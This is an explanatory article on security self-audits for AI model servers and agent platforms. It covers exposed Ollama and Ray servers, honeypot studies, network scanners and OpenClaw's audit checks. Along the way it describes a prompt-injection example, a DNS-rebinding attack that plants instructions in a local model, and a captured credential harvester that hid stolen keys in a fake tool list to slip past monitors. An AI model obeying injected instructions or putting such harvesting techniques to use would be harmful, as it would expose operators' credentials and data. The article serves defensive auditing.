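# Self-service security auditing tools for deployed AI agents and model servers

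## Model servers, agent platforms and how they end up exposed

People who run AI software on their own machines can check its security with free tools and no outside assessor, which is called a self-audit. Some of these tools scan the machine over the network, and some are commands that come with the software. Others examine an agent's add-ons or send the agent hostile messages to see how it reacts.

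Ollama, a popular program for running language models, listens by default on 127.0.0.1, an address that only software on the same computer can reach, according to its documentation. Someone who installs it on a desktop computer and wants to use the model from a laptop can follow the documentation and set `OLLAMA_HOST` to `0.0.0.0:11434`. Ollama then listens on every network connection the computer has, so the laptop can connect, but so can every other device on the same network. If the router forwards that port, or if Ollama is running on a rented server with a public address, anyone on the internet can connect too. Ollama's local API requires no login. The setting looks the same in all these situations and the owner gets no notice of which one applies, but a self-audit can help them find out.

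### What an operator is running

A model server, such as Ollama or vLLM, loads a language model and answers requests over a network. vLLM is built for heavier traffic than Ollama. An agent platform, such as OpenClaw or Dify, lets a language model use tools, files and messaging accounts. Its gateway is the always-running process that accepts connections and passes them to the agent. A stranger who finds an open model server gets free computing and some control over the models stored there. An open gateway may give a stranger the same access as the agent, which on some machines includes the owner's mail.

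Operators extend agents with add-ons such as MCP servers and skills. An MCP server is a program that provides tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, a common format for describing and calling tools. A skill is an installable package of instructions, often with scripts, that adds an ability to an agent.

Two kinds of weakness are common in this field, and they need different treatment. The first is a known software vulnerability, which is listed under a public identifier called a CVE. For example, CVE-2024-37032 is a flaw in older versions of Ollama that lets attackers take over the machine, and updating Ollama fixes it. The second is prompt injection, where someone places text in content an AI reads so that the AI follows it as an instruction, such as a line in an incoming email telling the agent to forward the inbox. Software updates don't fully fix this problem.

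The operator is the person or organisation that installs, configures and runs the deployment. A downstream user relies on the deployment, or has data passing through it, without controlling its configuration, such as an employee who types into the office chatbot or a customer whose complaint the chatbot reads. Most self-audits need access that only the operator has. The *Security* page in the documentation for Ray, a framework for running code across many machines, divides roles in a similar way. It gives security duties to the developers and to whoever provides the computers, while "users" only interact with what the applications produce.

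### Why servers end up open

Developers of AI software often assume that operators will provide a trusted network. Hammouchi and Lenzini (2026), in *InferD*, argue that exposure is therefore a predictable result of the software's design, not just carelessness. Their main examples are Ollama and Ray. The details of both determine what an audit has to check.

Ollama's default is safe, as the opening case showed. Hou, Han and colleagues wrongly describe its API as public by default in their survey of exposed servers, discussed below. Hammouchi and Lenzini have the default right but go too far in calling network-wide exposure the "recommended" setup. The documentation offers it as the answer to operators who ask how to reach Ollama from elsewhere. Those instructions don't include a login, and neither do the same page's recipes for putting Ollama behind the web server nginx or publishing it through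 the tunnelling services ngrok and Cloudflare Tunnel. With a tunnel, Ollama still listens only on 127.0.0.1, so an operator who checks the listening address will see the safe value even though the public can reach the server through the tunnel. The documentation's example for Docker, which packages programs into containers, opens port 11434 on all of the host's network connections unless the operator adds an address.

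The stakes are higher with Ray because its purpose is to run other people's code. Its maintainers warn that anyone who can reach the ports of its dashboard or job service can execute arbitrary code on the cluster. According to *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* (Saglam, 2025), the open-source version enforced no authentication on those ports until November 2025. Attackers had already exploited this on a large scale in a campaign known as ShadowRay. Ray's documentation shows that version 2.52 introduced an optional secret token, version 2.59 turned it on by default for clusters on a single machine, and version 2.61 extends the default to all clusters, so older descriptions of the dashboard no longer fit every installation. In 2.59, however, the command for starting a cluster by hand still starts it unprotected, with a logged warning, if no token exists. The maintainers also insist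 that the token is an extra layer and that the cluster still needs an isolated network.

Sometimes other software exposes the server without the operator changing the setting. The Hacker News' *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026) described a case from August in which NVIDIA's NemoClaw, when it used Ollama on a Windows machine, left Ollama's API exposed without a login. An attacker could then plant lasting instructions in the model just by getting the operator to open a malicious web page. The page would use DNS rebinding, which makes a visitor's browser send requests to machines on the visitor's network.

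### How many servers are open

In *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, the most detailed survey of the problem, Hou, Han and colleagues (2025) searched for 15 programs, including model servers, chat interfaces and developer tools. They used FOFA, a search engine that indexes devices on the internet, and identified each program by a fingerprint, a pattern in the server's responses. For Ollama this was port 11434 together with the words "Ollama is running". They refined the searches against known installations and checked some of the results by hand. By 20 April 2025 they had found 320,102 services, of which 155,423 were Ollama.

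The researchers tested separately whether strangers could use the services they found. They collected 158 API endpoints (the addresses to which programs send particular requests) from the official documentation. They then sent requests, without logging in, to a random sample of each program's servers, large enough for a 5% margin of error. Of the Ollama servers, 309 of 384 responded, or about 80%, compared with 10 of 362 for vLLM and 2 of 381 for Open WebUI, a chat page that people often put in front of Ollama.

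Scaling each sample up to its full group suggests that roughly 133,000 of the 320,102 services answered strangers, and about 125,000 of those are Ollama. The total also includes nearly 39,000 installations of Jupyter, Gradio and FastAPI, which are general programming tools that may have no language model behind them. The services don't all have separate operators, since 6,206 of them shared one domain name and two IP addresses. Hou and colleagues attribute such clusters to mass-produced hosting, though decoys would look much the same.

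What a stranger could do varied by request. For the 384 Ollama servers the rates were as follows.

| Request sent without a login | Share that responded |
|---|---|
| List the installed models | 75.3% |
| Download a model onto the server | 66.7% |
| Generate text | 57.3% |
| Upload a model from the server to a registry | 54.2% |
| Delete a model | 28.4% |
| Create a model | 8.6% |
| Report the software version | 2.3% |

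The high rates at the top of the table are more reliable than the low rates at the bottom. The researchers describe their requests as read-only and non-destructive, so a response to "delete" presumably means that the server handled the call, not that it deleted a model. They attribute the low rates to operators locking down some functions. That is hard to reconcile with an API that requires no login for any local request, and the way the team sent or classified its probes may explain part of the difference.

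Newer counts do not show a consistent trend. In the most recent, on 10 November 2026, the security company Rapid7 found 7,675 open Ollama servers, as reported by Cornelißen (2026) in *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren*. Germany had the most, with 1,306, ahead of China and the United States. The difference from the earlier figure of 155,423 almost certainly does not reflect a collapse in the number of exposed servers. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, published in January 2026 with the scanning company Censys, counted 175,108 distinct Ollama hosts in 130 countries over 293 days, but many of them may not have been online at the same time. A search on Shodan, a competitor of FOFA, returned 1,139 Ollama servers in September 2025 and over 25,000 the following April. In *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, the blogger insecurestack, who repeated the search, attributes some of that increase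 to Shodan getting better at recognising Ollama.

Counts of exposed servers also depend on the standard of proof. In *Revisiting and Expanding the IPv6 Periphery*, Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026) counted a server only if it had an open port, gave a reply typical of the software, and returned a list of models or similar data. They confirmed one exposed Ollama server among 281.9 million devices. Nearly all of those devices were routers and similar equipment, which are unlikely to run a language model, and the researchers warn against concluding that exposure is rare.

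The better evidence of a trend comes from Censys, which measured the same thing twice. It found that AI infrastructure exposed on the internet grew by 63% in nine months, while exposure of industrial control systems rose 4%, according to *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds* (Pogorelec, 2026). In September, *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reported that researchers at Mysterium VPN had counted 36,769 exposed AI endpoints and found an HTTP authentication gate on only 2% of them. An application's own login page may not count as such a gate, so the share with some kind of protection could be higher.

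### Who goes looking for them

Open servers do harm mainly when strangers find them, which Rapid7's scan suggests is happening. By Cornelißen's account, 4,209 of the 7,675 servers (54.8%) showed signs of outside access. The signs were in the servers' model lists, which anyone can read and which include models that a stranger loads or creates. On 3,091 servers, Rapid7 found odd marker names such as `zzvitals-beacon`, some of which contained the server's own IP address. On 1,817, it found models that somebody had loaded from a bare IP address.

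To see what visitors try to do, researchers use honeypots, decoy systems that exist only to record them. InferD, which Hammouchi and Lenzini built at the University of Luxembourg, imitates 14 AI services. Nine are programs that people host themselves, including Ollama, vLLM, Jupyter and the OpenClaw gateway. The other five are cloud-style interfaces, including the OpenAI and Anthropic APIs and an MCP server. None of the decoys runs a model. InferD answers with prepared replies, varying small details so that they don't repeat exactly, and logs the actions visitors request without carrying them out. A firewall rule stops the decoys from opening outbound connections, so an attacker cannot use them against anyone else.

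The two researchers ran InferD on one server for eight weeks, from May to July 2026, without advertising it. The first probes came within hours, and the server received 24,192 requests from 2,342 addresses in total. Most of this was browsing, as 71% of the addresses sent only one request and 64% of all requests were for the front page or the list of models. A substantial share of the addresses belonged to known scanning services, which map the internet for research or business.

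Visitors from three addresses behaved very differently. They sent 601 requests to the imitation of LiteLLM, a proxy that puts many model providers behind one interface and therefore tends to hold many access keys. LiteLLM can test whether an MCP server works. Some MCP servers are local programs that LiteLLM has to start itself, so the test request for them contains the command to run. Anyone who can send that request can choose a command for the machine to execute. The visitors sent a command to run Python with an encoded program attached.

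Hammouchi and Lenzini decoded the program and found that it was a purpose-built credential harvester. On a real server it would have searched the settings of every running process for about 80 kinds of key and password, read LiteLLM's configuration file, and searched the folders where containers keep secrets. It would then have requested the machine's identity from the cloud provider and used that to open the operator's password stores. The program put the data it collected into the description field of a made-up tool list and returned it as the reply to the original request, so a monitor that watches for suspicious outbound connections would have missed it. A second, larger version arrived three days later and added support for Microsoft Azure and Kubernetes, which suggests that somebody was still developing the program.

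These results come from one server, so they don't give a rate of attack, and the three addresses may or may not belong to one group. InferD's components for detecting autonomous AI attackers and the use of stolen credentials recorded nothing, and a sophisticated visitor could identify the decoy by asking any question that takes real reasoning. Still, a second honeypot project received a similar mix of traffic. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes 14 decoys that the company Vectoral set up in late October to gather data for its fraud-detection product. They imitated LiteLLM, vLLM and Ollama, and received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses in four weeks. The first malicious request came within five hours. About three quarters of the requests only took inventory, and roughly 6% of the addresses ever asked a model to generate anything.

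An operator who exposes a server by mistake probably has hours before the first visitor, and most visitors will only record what they find. The danger is in how those records are used later. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, October 2026) reports on attackers who built an AI agent that takes over exposed models and uses them to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency.

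### Four kinds of check

In the opening case, a scan from outside the owner's network would show whether strangers can get in from there, but it would not detect a malicious skill on the same machine or an agent that obeys instructions in its incoming mail. Operators therefore have four kinds of check to choose from. Each produces findings. A finding is one reported problem, usually with a severity, supporting evidence and a suggested fix.

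| Kind of check | What it examines | What it can see | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network scan | Replies to requests from another machine | Open ports, the software and often its version, functions that work without a login | Settings and files inside the machine |
| Built-in configuration audit, such as OpenClaw's audit command | The platform's own settings and files | Risky listening addresses, missing logins, loose file permissions, overly powerful tools | Routers, proxies and tunnels that the platform has no record of |
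| Add-on inspection | The code and text of skills and MCP servers | Suspicious commands, hidden instructions, known malicious packages | Content that an add-on fetches only after the inspection |
| Conversation test | The running agent's answers and actions | Whether the agent gives away secrets or follows injected instructions | Attacks outside the test set, and open ports |

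## Scanning a server from the network: identifying the software and matching known flaws

A network scan tries to identify the AI software running at an address and its version, then checks whether that version has a published flaw. AI-Infra-Guard, a free tool from the Chinese company Tencent, has a module for this, along with others that inspect MCP servers and skills or test running agents. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), written by the tool's developers, describes the scanning module in enough detail to follow a scan from the first request to the final score. Readers can also use the description to predict where a scan will go wrong, which the paper covers in much less detail.

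### From an address to a product name

The operator enters the address of a running service. The introductory page for Tencent's *A.I.G* gives the example `http://192.168.1.100:11434` for an Ollama server on a local network. The operator can also enter a whole range, such as `192.168.1.0/24`, which helps when they don't know what their colleagues have installed. The scanner can then look for open ports, using the port scanner nmap and a short list of ports that AI software tends to use. Someone has to keep that list current. Port 18789, which OpenClaw uses, was added only in March 2026, according to Tencent's *AI-Infra-Guard v4.1* (2026). The scanner may miss a service on an unusual port unless the operator enters the port.

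Next, the scanner requests a series of web paths from each service. The paths come from fingerprint rules, each of which pairs one or more paths with a condition that the reply must meet. Many rules use the front page, so the scanner fetches it once and reuses the reply. Most other paths need a separate request, so even a single server receives many requests.

A condition can refer to four parts of the reply and use four operators.

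| Element | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `body` | The text of the reply |
| `header` | The technical information that precedes the text |
| `icon` | A number computed from the site's icon, the small picture in a browser tab |
| `hash` | A number computed from the reply as a whole |
| `=` | Contains this text |
| `==` | Is exactly this text |
| `!=` | Does not contain this text |
| `~=` | Matches this regular expression (a formula for patterns in text) |

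The rule for Dify's web console is `body="<title>Dify</title>" || icon="97378986"`. The two bars mean "or", so the scanner reports Dify if the page has that title or if its icon produces that number. Other rules use `&&` for "and". Most of them only check whether the reply contains certain words, because regular expressions are slower to evaluate.

The icon number uses the same format as FOFA, the search engine Hou and colleagues used for their survey. Icons rarely change between releases, so one number can identify both old and new installations. The Dify rule would miss an installation whose owner had replaced both the title and the icon. It would also match a honeypot that copies the title.

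### Reading the version

The scanner looks for a version only after a fingerprint matches. It sends another request and uses a regular expression to extract the version number from the reply. A few products require steps that a rule can't describe. For MLflow, which tracks machine-learning experiments, the scanner runs a small dedicated program that loads the front page, finds the address of a JavaScript file there, downloads the file and searches it for the version.

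The scanner then has to make the versions comparable, because AI projects number their releases in irregular ways. The model server llama.cpp, for instance, uses build numbers such as b7824. Yang and colleagues call this step normalisation and give these examples:

| Version as the server reports it | Version the scanner compares |
|---|---|
| v1.2.3 | 1.2.3 |
| b7824 | 7824 |
| 2.3.dev | 2.3.0 |
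| 1.0.0rc1 | 1.0.0 |
| latest | Higher than any real version |
| (empty) | 0 |

Removing the "v" or the "b" does no harm, but the other conversions are guesses. The scanner treats a development snapshot (".dev") or a release candidate ("rc1") as the finished release, although both come out before it. Many projects label their newest build "latest", but the label doesn't indicate how old a particular copy is.

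### Matching the version to known flaws

Vulnerability rules use the same small language, but they check the server's version instead of its reply. For example, if the rule is `version < "0.8.0"` and the server runs an earlier version, the scanner reports the flaw with its CVE number, severity and suggested fix.

In June 2026 the catalogue had 107 fingerprint rules and 1,443 vulnerability rules, covering 75 components (products such as Ollama or Dify). Version 4.5.0, from late July, had 1,888 vulnerability rules covering 130 components, according to Cankurt's *AI-Infra-Guard*. A month later, Tencent's *AI-Infra-Guard v4.6.0* (2026) reported more than 2,000 CVEs and four additional components. Yang and colleagues themselves note that such counts measure scope, not effectiveness. The rules are also concentrated in a few products. Tencent's *AI-Infra-Guard v4.1.15* (2026) listed 655 flaws for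 OpenClaw alone, out of a little over 1,600, so about 40% of the catalogue was of no use to someone running only Ollama.

To see how the matching can fail, suppose a model server has a serious flaw in every version before 0.8.0, and an organisation runs five copies of it.

| Server | Version it reports | Version compared | Finding? | Really vulnerable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old installation | 0.7.4 | 0.7.4 | Yes | Yes |
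| Recent installation | 0.9.1 | 0.9.1 | No | No |
| Year-old copy of 0.6.2 with the label "latest" | latest | Above 0.8.0 | No | Yes |
| Copy of 0.7.4 that a software distributor has repaired | 0.7.4 | 0.7.4 | Yes | No |
| Release candidate from before the repair | 0.8.0rc1 | 0.8.0 | No | Yes |

Three of the five servers are vulnerable and the scanner flags one of them, so its recall (the share of vulnerable servers that it flags) is one in three. It also flags one server that isn't vulnerable, so its precision (the share of flagged servers that are vulnerable) is one in two. The example illustrates these errors, but nobody has measured how common they are in practice.

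The "latest" error is the worst of these because the server with the oldest software gets the cleanest result. It occurs only if the server reports its version as "latest". Software installed from a package labelled "latest" doesn't trigger the error if it reports its real version number.

The false alarm in the fourth row comes from a common practice called backporting. Linux distributors, for example, often fix a flaw in the older version they already ship instead of moving to the new one, so that nothing else changes for their customers. The version number stays the same, so the scanner reports a flaw that has already been fixed. In their study of exposed devices, Xie and colleagues warn that matching versions to CVEs may overstate the danger because of backported patches, incomplete version numbers and vendors' own modifications, and they treat their own CVE counts only as indicators.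 To settle such a case, the operator has to check the package on the machine and the distributor's security notices.

Mistakes in the catalogue can also hide flaws. Tencent's *AI-Infra-Guard v4.5.0* (2026) reports that the maintainers deleted four CVE rules with no corresponding fingerprint, repaired four rule files that the scanner could not parse, and corrected product names whose capitalization did not match the fingerprint's. A rule under the wrong name would probably never have applied to any server, and the operator would have seen no sign of the problem.

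### When the scanner cannot read a version

A scanner may recognise a product but fail to get its version, as seems to have happened with most of the Ollama servers that Hou and colleagues sampled. Yang and colleagues give two conflicting accounts of what AI-Infra-Guard does in that case. In one, the scanner applies a rule only if the rule has no version condition or the product's known version meets it. The scanner would then skip most of its catalogue without notice when it couldn't read the version. In the other, the scanner favours recall and reports a flaw based on the product's identity alone when it cannot extract a version. The operator would then get every flaw on record for that product, including those fixed long ago. Yang and colleagues probably intend the second account, since they repeat it when they list the module's strengths. Treating an empty version as 0 also has this effect,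 because 0 is lower than any version in a rule.

Tencent added 281 OpenClaw flaws to the catalogue on 23 March 2026. According to Tencent's *AI-Infra-Guard v4.1.3* (2026), the OpenClaw fingerprint could not extract the version until 9 April, when the catalogue had 451 flaws for the product. If the scanner worked as intended, during those two and a half weeks it would have reported the same long list of findings for a fully updated gateway as for one that had not been updated for months.

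If a scan lists a product without a version number, the operator should therefore look up the version on the machine before doing anything else, whether the scan reported many findings or none.

### Three grades of evidence

The developers sort findings into three grades, and the difference matters more to an operator than the severity label does.

A rule produces a verified finding by requesting something a server should never give out and checking the response. If an unauthenticated request returns a file containing a working password, the problem is real whatever version the server runs.

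A version-based finding means that the reported version falls within the range that a published advisory gives for a flaw. Of the 1,443 rules in June, 1,356 (94%) had a version condition, so they can produce the errors in the example above.

The remaining 87 rules have no version condition, so each one produces an inferred finding for every copy of its product that the scanner recognises. Some describe flaws that affect all versions. Others cover problems that nobody has publicly demonstrated, including one that Tencent found and had not published. Updating the software does not remove an inferred finding, which disappears only when Tencent changes the rule.

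Yang and colleagues claim near-zero false positives for the signatures they have encoded. That is plausible for recognising a Dify page and for the verified findings, but it cannot be true of reports that a particular machine is vulnerable, because their scanner deliberately includes flaws that may not apply.

The scanner then computes a security score by deducting points from a full score according to the severity of each finding. Every error described so far also affects the score, so a neglected server that reports its version as "latest" can keep all its points while a repaired one loses some. On 11 June 2026, Tencent changed how the scanner deducts points, so earlier and later scores may not be comparable.

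### Servers that look alike

Every step after the first depends on identifying the product correctly. If the scanner mistakes one product for another, it looks up the wrong list of flaws.

Model servers are easy to confuse because many are designed to imitate OpenAI's API, so that programs written for OpenAI's service also work with a local model. A request to `/v1/models` therefore returns a list of models in much the same format from vLLM, llama.cpp, LiteLLM and many others. Servers can also share a default port. Cisco's *Detecting Exposed LLM Servers* gives port 8000 for both vLLM and llama.cpp. Error messages overlap too. Xie and colleagues used a "Not Found" reply in a certain format as one sign of vLLM, but this is the standard error of programs built with FastAPI, whether or not they involve AI. They paired it with a search for the name "vLLM".

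AIMap, a free tool from the security company Bishop Fox, first sends requests that only one product should answer in a particular way, according to its creator, Aashiq Ramachandran, quoted in Help Net Security's *AIMap*. Ollama returns "Ollama is running" on its front page, vLLM has a `/version` path, and LiteLLM's `/health` reply contains its own name. AIMap requests `/v1/models` only if none of these fits, and then records a generic server with an OpenAI-style interface.

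When Help Net Security's article appeared, AIMap had no specific fingerprints for llama.cpp, LM Studio, Jan or NVIDIA's Triton and put them in its generic group. With only a generic label, a scanner can report that a server requires no login, but it can't look up known flaws because it doesn't know which product is running. Julius, another free fingerprinting tool, identifies llama.cpp by the owner name `llamacpp` in its model list or by its server header, and LM Studio by a path specific to it, according to the tool's release notes (Praetorian, 2026).

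Sending specific probes first does not help if one product also imitates another's specific responses. Julius used to recognise Ollama partly by its `/api/tags` path, but the model servers SGLang and KoboldCpp also respond on that path, so Julius reported them as Ollama. According to Praetorian's *Julius v0.2.0*, the developers fixed this by also requiring a `families` field in the response. In the same release, they removed overly generic rules for three other products. Praetorian's *Your Attack Surface Now Includes LLM Infrastructure. Julius Finds It* (2026) reports that tests against live servers had found 14 detection bugs in existing rules.

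Errors like this affect researchers and operators differently. NuClide Research's *aimap* (unrelated to Bishop Fox's tool of nearly the same name) requires several matching signs for each product, because a false positive rate of 0.1% still produces 10 wrong findings in a survey of 10,000 hosts. An operator with three servers can ignore random errors at that rate, but not systematic ones like this, because anyone who scanned an SGLang server with the old version of Julius would have got the wrong answer every time.

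### Checking for missing logins and leaked files

For an operator like the Ollama user in the opening case, the most useful checks test whether the server requires a login, not which version it runs. The scanner requests something that should need a login and looks at the status code, the number a web server returns to summarize its reply. AIMap requests paths such as `/v1/models` and treats 200 (success) as a sign that no login exists, and 401 or 403 (refused) as a sign that one does. A header in the refusal often shows which kind of login the server expects, such as a password or an API key.

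The same idea works for vLLM, which requires no API key unless the operator starts it with the `--api-key` option. *vLLM OpenAI-Compatible API* (2026), an entry in the catalogue of the scanning service Pentest-Tools, describes a check that reports a finding if a stranger can read the list of models. Model names can reveal what a company is working on, and a server that lets strangers read the list will often let them run the models too.

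A server that lists its models without a login will often, but not always, answer prompts without one too. Ramachandran overstates this by describing a 200 reply as proof that an endpoint is wide open. Intruder, a security company, sent the word "Hello" to over 5,000 Ollama servers that listed a model without a login, and 31% of them answered. The rest may have included decoys and servers that were too slow or had too little memory to run the model. An operator whose model list is readable without a login has good reason to close the server, but the list is weak evidence of what strangers have been able to do with it.

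Some servers require a login on one path but not on another, so a 401 from `/v1/models` doesn't prove that every path requires one. AIMap could not yet detect this difference when Help Net Security published its article. An operator who gets a 401 should also try the other paths in the server's documentation.

Where the scanner runs also affects the result. l22-io's small tool *llmaudit* looks for model servers on the operator's own computer. Its sample output reports "Unauthenticated model access" as critical for an Ollama server at 127.0.0.1, and one remedy it suggests is binding Ollama to 127.0.0.1. But every normal Ollama installation answers without a login at that address, so the finding would be the same for a safe server and one open to the internet. To tell them apart, the operator has to run the scan from another device.

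Bishop Fox's AIMap begins its discovery scans with a Shodan search, even when the operator limits them to a range of addresses, according to the project's documentation. It is therefore suited to finding what a company has exposed on the internet. It won't discover a server that is reachable only within an office, but AI-Infra-Guard, Julius or NuClide's aimap can check such a server directly.

Tools also rate the severity of a missing login differently. AIMap's risk score runs from 0 to 10, with 4 points for no login, 1 for a visible list of models and half a point for an unencrypted connection. A plain open Ollama server gets 5.5, which counts as medium. Tenable's *Ollama の認証されていないアクセス* (2026) rates the same condition critical in the Nessus scanner, because anyone who can reach the server can use the entire API. Tenable's rating is the better guide for an operator. In AIMap, high scores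 go only to servers that combine several problems, such as a missing login and a tool that runs code. This makes sense for sorting thousands of hosts, but a medium score could lead the owner of a single server to put off the repair.

The remaining direct check looks for leaked configuration files. Agents and AI coding tools keep their settings in files with well-known names, such as `.cursor/mcp.json` or `claude_desktop_config.json`, and these files often contain keys for other services. Someone who publishes a project folder through a web server may expose these files too. AI-Infra-Guard has requested 13 such paths since April 2026. It reports a finding only if the reply is valid JSON, the format these files use, which rules out servers that answer every request with their home page. For `.env` files, which hold passwords and keys as plain text, the reply must contain something that looks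 like an actual key. Tencent's *AI-Infra-Guard v4.1.6* (2026) records that the developers changed this last condition and then restored it.

Both checks count as verified findings, but the test for `.env` files is stronger. A server that answers unknown paths with a JSON error message could falsely pass the other test, unless the rule has further conditions. The operator can check in seconds by opening the address in a browser, and if the file is there, the keys in it are exposed.

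### General-purpose scanners

Nuclei, a free general-purpose security scanner from ProjectDiscovery, uses templates, which are short files that define a request and the reply that would indicate a problem. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their own rules follow this approach. In their comparison of tools, they give Nuclei partial credit for checking infrastructure and none for recognising AI products. NuClide Research makes the broader claim that generic scanners don't identify such products as AI services.

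General-purpose vulnerability scanners now include some checks for AI software. ProjectDiscovery's *Nuclei Templates v10.4.0* includes a template for a CVE in Langflow, a tool for building agents, among new checks for ordinary web software. The Pentest-Tools check for open vLLM servers runs on Nuclei, and Nessus has a family of checks called "Artificial Intelligence". AIMap uses Nuclei with five templates that Bishop Fox wrote for it, and also sends its own requests.

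The more lasting difference is in the evidence each tool produces. A template that sends a request and confirms an unsafe reply produces something like Tencent's verified findings, but someone has to write one for each flaw. A version rule takes a minute to write once an advisory is out, which is how AI-Infra-Guard covers so many CVEs, but it provides weaker evidence. An operator can combine the two by using AI-Infra-Guard to list what is running and which flaws might apply, then checking whether Nuclei has templates for the ones that matter. Some templates try to trigger the flaw, so they belong on systems that the operator owns or has permission to test.

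### How accurate the scanners are

There is no known independent test of how accurately network scanners identify AI services or match them to flaws. Such a test would need servers whose products, versions and patches are known, including difficult cases such as backported patches, and would count both missed flaws and false alarms. Yang and colleagues report no such measurement for their infrastructure module.

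The available evidence comes from the tools' makers. In its release notes, Praetorian says that it tests each Julius rule against live copies of the product and against other AI servers to confirm that there are no false positives, but it also lists false positives in earlier rules. NuClide Research adds a permanent test for every kind of false match its surveys find. This is good practice, but the tests don't cover servers that its tool never recognised.

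Operators can test a scanner by first scanning a machine whose software they already know and checking whether the report has the right product and version. If the version is missing or wrong, they shouldn't rely on the scanner's CVE findings for that product on other machines.

### Flaws that no catalogue lists

Even a scanner that made none of these errors would report only flaws that were already documented. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for undocumented flaws in vLLM and SGLang by fuzzing, which means feeding a program large numbers of varied inputs until something breaks. The paper's tool, GRIEF, mainly varies the timing, meaning which requests overlap, which ones the client cancels, and how they compete for memory. When a reply looks suspicious, GRIEF repeats the sequence under controlled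 conditions to rule out the normal randomness of language models.

The researchers spent eight hours on each server and, after a confirmation step, had 15 potential vulnerabilities, though their summary table accounts for only 13. Developers confirmed 10 of them. Two had CVE numbers when the study came out, so a CVE catalogue could have contained at most two of the 15.

One flaw mixed up different users' data in the KV cache, where model servers save time by storing intermediate results for text they have already processed. The team had a model solve school mathematics problems on their own, alongside an ordinary request, and alongside a request that triggered the flaw. Answers stayed stable in the first two cases. In the third, some were wrong but still fluent and well formatted, and the server reported no error. Three unrelated trigger texts produced exactly the same wrong output, so the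 attacker could corrupt an answer but apparently not choose what it said.

Another flaw let one client nearly halt a vLLM server. Eight other clients normally waited about 12 milliseconds for the first piece of an answer. While the attacker repeated one permitted request, never more than one at a time, only 16 of the other clients' requests got any answer in 47 minutes, and those typically waited 19 seconds. The server never crashed, and it recovered as soon as the attacker stopped. On SGLang, GRIEF took about two minutes to find a combination of 53 events that crashed the server, although each request in it was valid.

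A scan that requests the version and model list from these servers would find nothing unusual. Once a flaw has a CVE and someone has written a rule for it, the scanner can flag the affected versions, with the same errors as any other version rule. Until then, requiring a login gives only limited protection, because Zhao and colleagues assume the attacker is an ordinary client with permission to use the server.

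## OpenClaw's built-in security audit

Network scans don't show some of the most important facts about an agent, such as which commands it may run and whose messages it acts on. OpenClaw's `openclaw security audit` command reads these settings from files on the operator's machine. No other agent platform is known to have a self-audit as detailed.

By default, OpenClaw restricts who can reach the agent. According to OpenClaw's *Security* page, the gateway normally listens only on the loopback address, 127.0.0.1. Most messaging channels (connections to services such as WhatsApp and Discord) answer an unknown sender with a pairing code, which the owner must approve. The agent takes part only in group chats the owner has listed.

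The defaults are much looser about what the agent can do for someone who reaches it. According to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, the agent can run any command on the host computer without asking. That is reasonable for an assistant that takes messages only from its owner. Many of the audit's most serious findings concern operators who have given more people access to the agent without limiting what it can do.

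### What the command reads and reports

The plain audit command reads OpenClaw's configuration and file permissions, the rules for each messaging channel, and the records of installed plugins. It changes nothing and, according to OpenClaw's *Security CLI*, doesn't contact the gateway or load any plugin's code, so operators can run it routinely.

Adding `--deep` makes the audit connect to the running gateway, search plugin and skill code for suspicious patterns, and run any security checks that plugins supply. *Security Audit Example* (2026) shows an operator's February results for an installation they had already secured. The plain audit produced no critical findings, one warning and one informational note, but the deep audit added a critical finding about plugin code.

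Each finding has a fixed identifier, a severity (info, warn or critical), a title, and a detail line that usually quotes the setting responsible. Most also include a suggested fix. For example, `gateway.bind_no_auth` is critical, and the suggested fix is to set a login for the gateway or make it listen only on loopback. OpenClaw's *Security audit checks* gives a partial list of about 120 identifiers, with the setting to change for each. Because the identifiers stay the same, an operator can compare this month's audit with last month's, or use the `--json` option to pass the results to a script. The audit counts the findings at each severity but, unlike AI-Infra-Guard, doesn't compute an overall score.

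The documentation explains what most checks are for but often leaves out their exact conditions. Some of these conditions appear in a copy of OpenClaw's source code from April 2026, but the current version may differ in places.

### The families of checks

OpenClaw keeps its settings, credentials and conversation transcripts in a folder called `~/.openclaw`, and one group of checks tests whether other accounts on the computer can read or change its contents. `fs.config.perms_world_readable` is critical because the main settings file may contain access tokens. `fs.config.perms_writable` is critical because another account could rewrite the login rules. A related warning, `fs.synced_dir`, flags folders that a service such as Dropbox copies to other devices. OpenClaw's April code detects these by searching the folder's path for the names of iCloud, Dropbox, Google Drive and OneDrive, so it would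 miss a folder that another program syncs.

The gateway checks cover both where the gateway listens and how it verifies callers. The audit reports `gateway.bind_no_auth` as critical when the gateway listens beyond loopback without a token or password, unless a trusted proxy handles the login. `gateway.loopback_no_auth` is also critical, even though loopback is normally the safe address, because a reverse proxy can accept outside connections and pass them to a program on the same machine. The tunnels that can expose an Ollama server publicly create the same problem.

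According to OpenClaw's *Network exposure*, the current gateway, when it has no login, rejects connections that carry a proxy's headers unless the operator has listed that proxy as trusted. A proxy that adds no such headers would presumably look like a local program.

Other services can set the agent to work by sending events, such as the arrival of an email, to addresses called webhooks. The services identify themselves with a token. `hooks.token_reuse_gateway_token` is critical because any service holding the webhook token can also log in to the gateway. If the operator supplies the gateway's password only when starting it, the audit can't find the password in the files, so the operator has to pass it as an option for the audit to compare it with the webhook token. `hooks.allowed_agent_ids_unrestricted` appears when callers can choose which agent handles an event, since they could pick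 the one with the most powerful tools.

An agent can also operate a web browser, which may be logged in to the owner's accounts. The audit reports `browser.control_no_auth` as critical when the interface for controlling the browser doesn't require a login. It gives the warning `browser.remote_cdp_http` when the agent controls a browser on another machine over an unencrypted connection.

OpenClaw can run an agent's commands in a sandbox, a Docker container separated from the rest of the computer, but only if the operator turns it on. Some operators write detailed settings for the container but forget to turn the sandbox on, which the audit reports as `sandbox.docker_config_mode_off`. Others turn it on but give it access to the host's system folders, its credentials or the socket that controls Docker. The audit reports this as `sandbox.dangerous_bind_mount`, a critical finding, because commands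 in the container could then affect the host.

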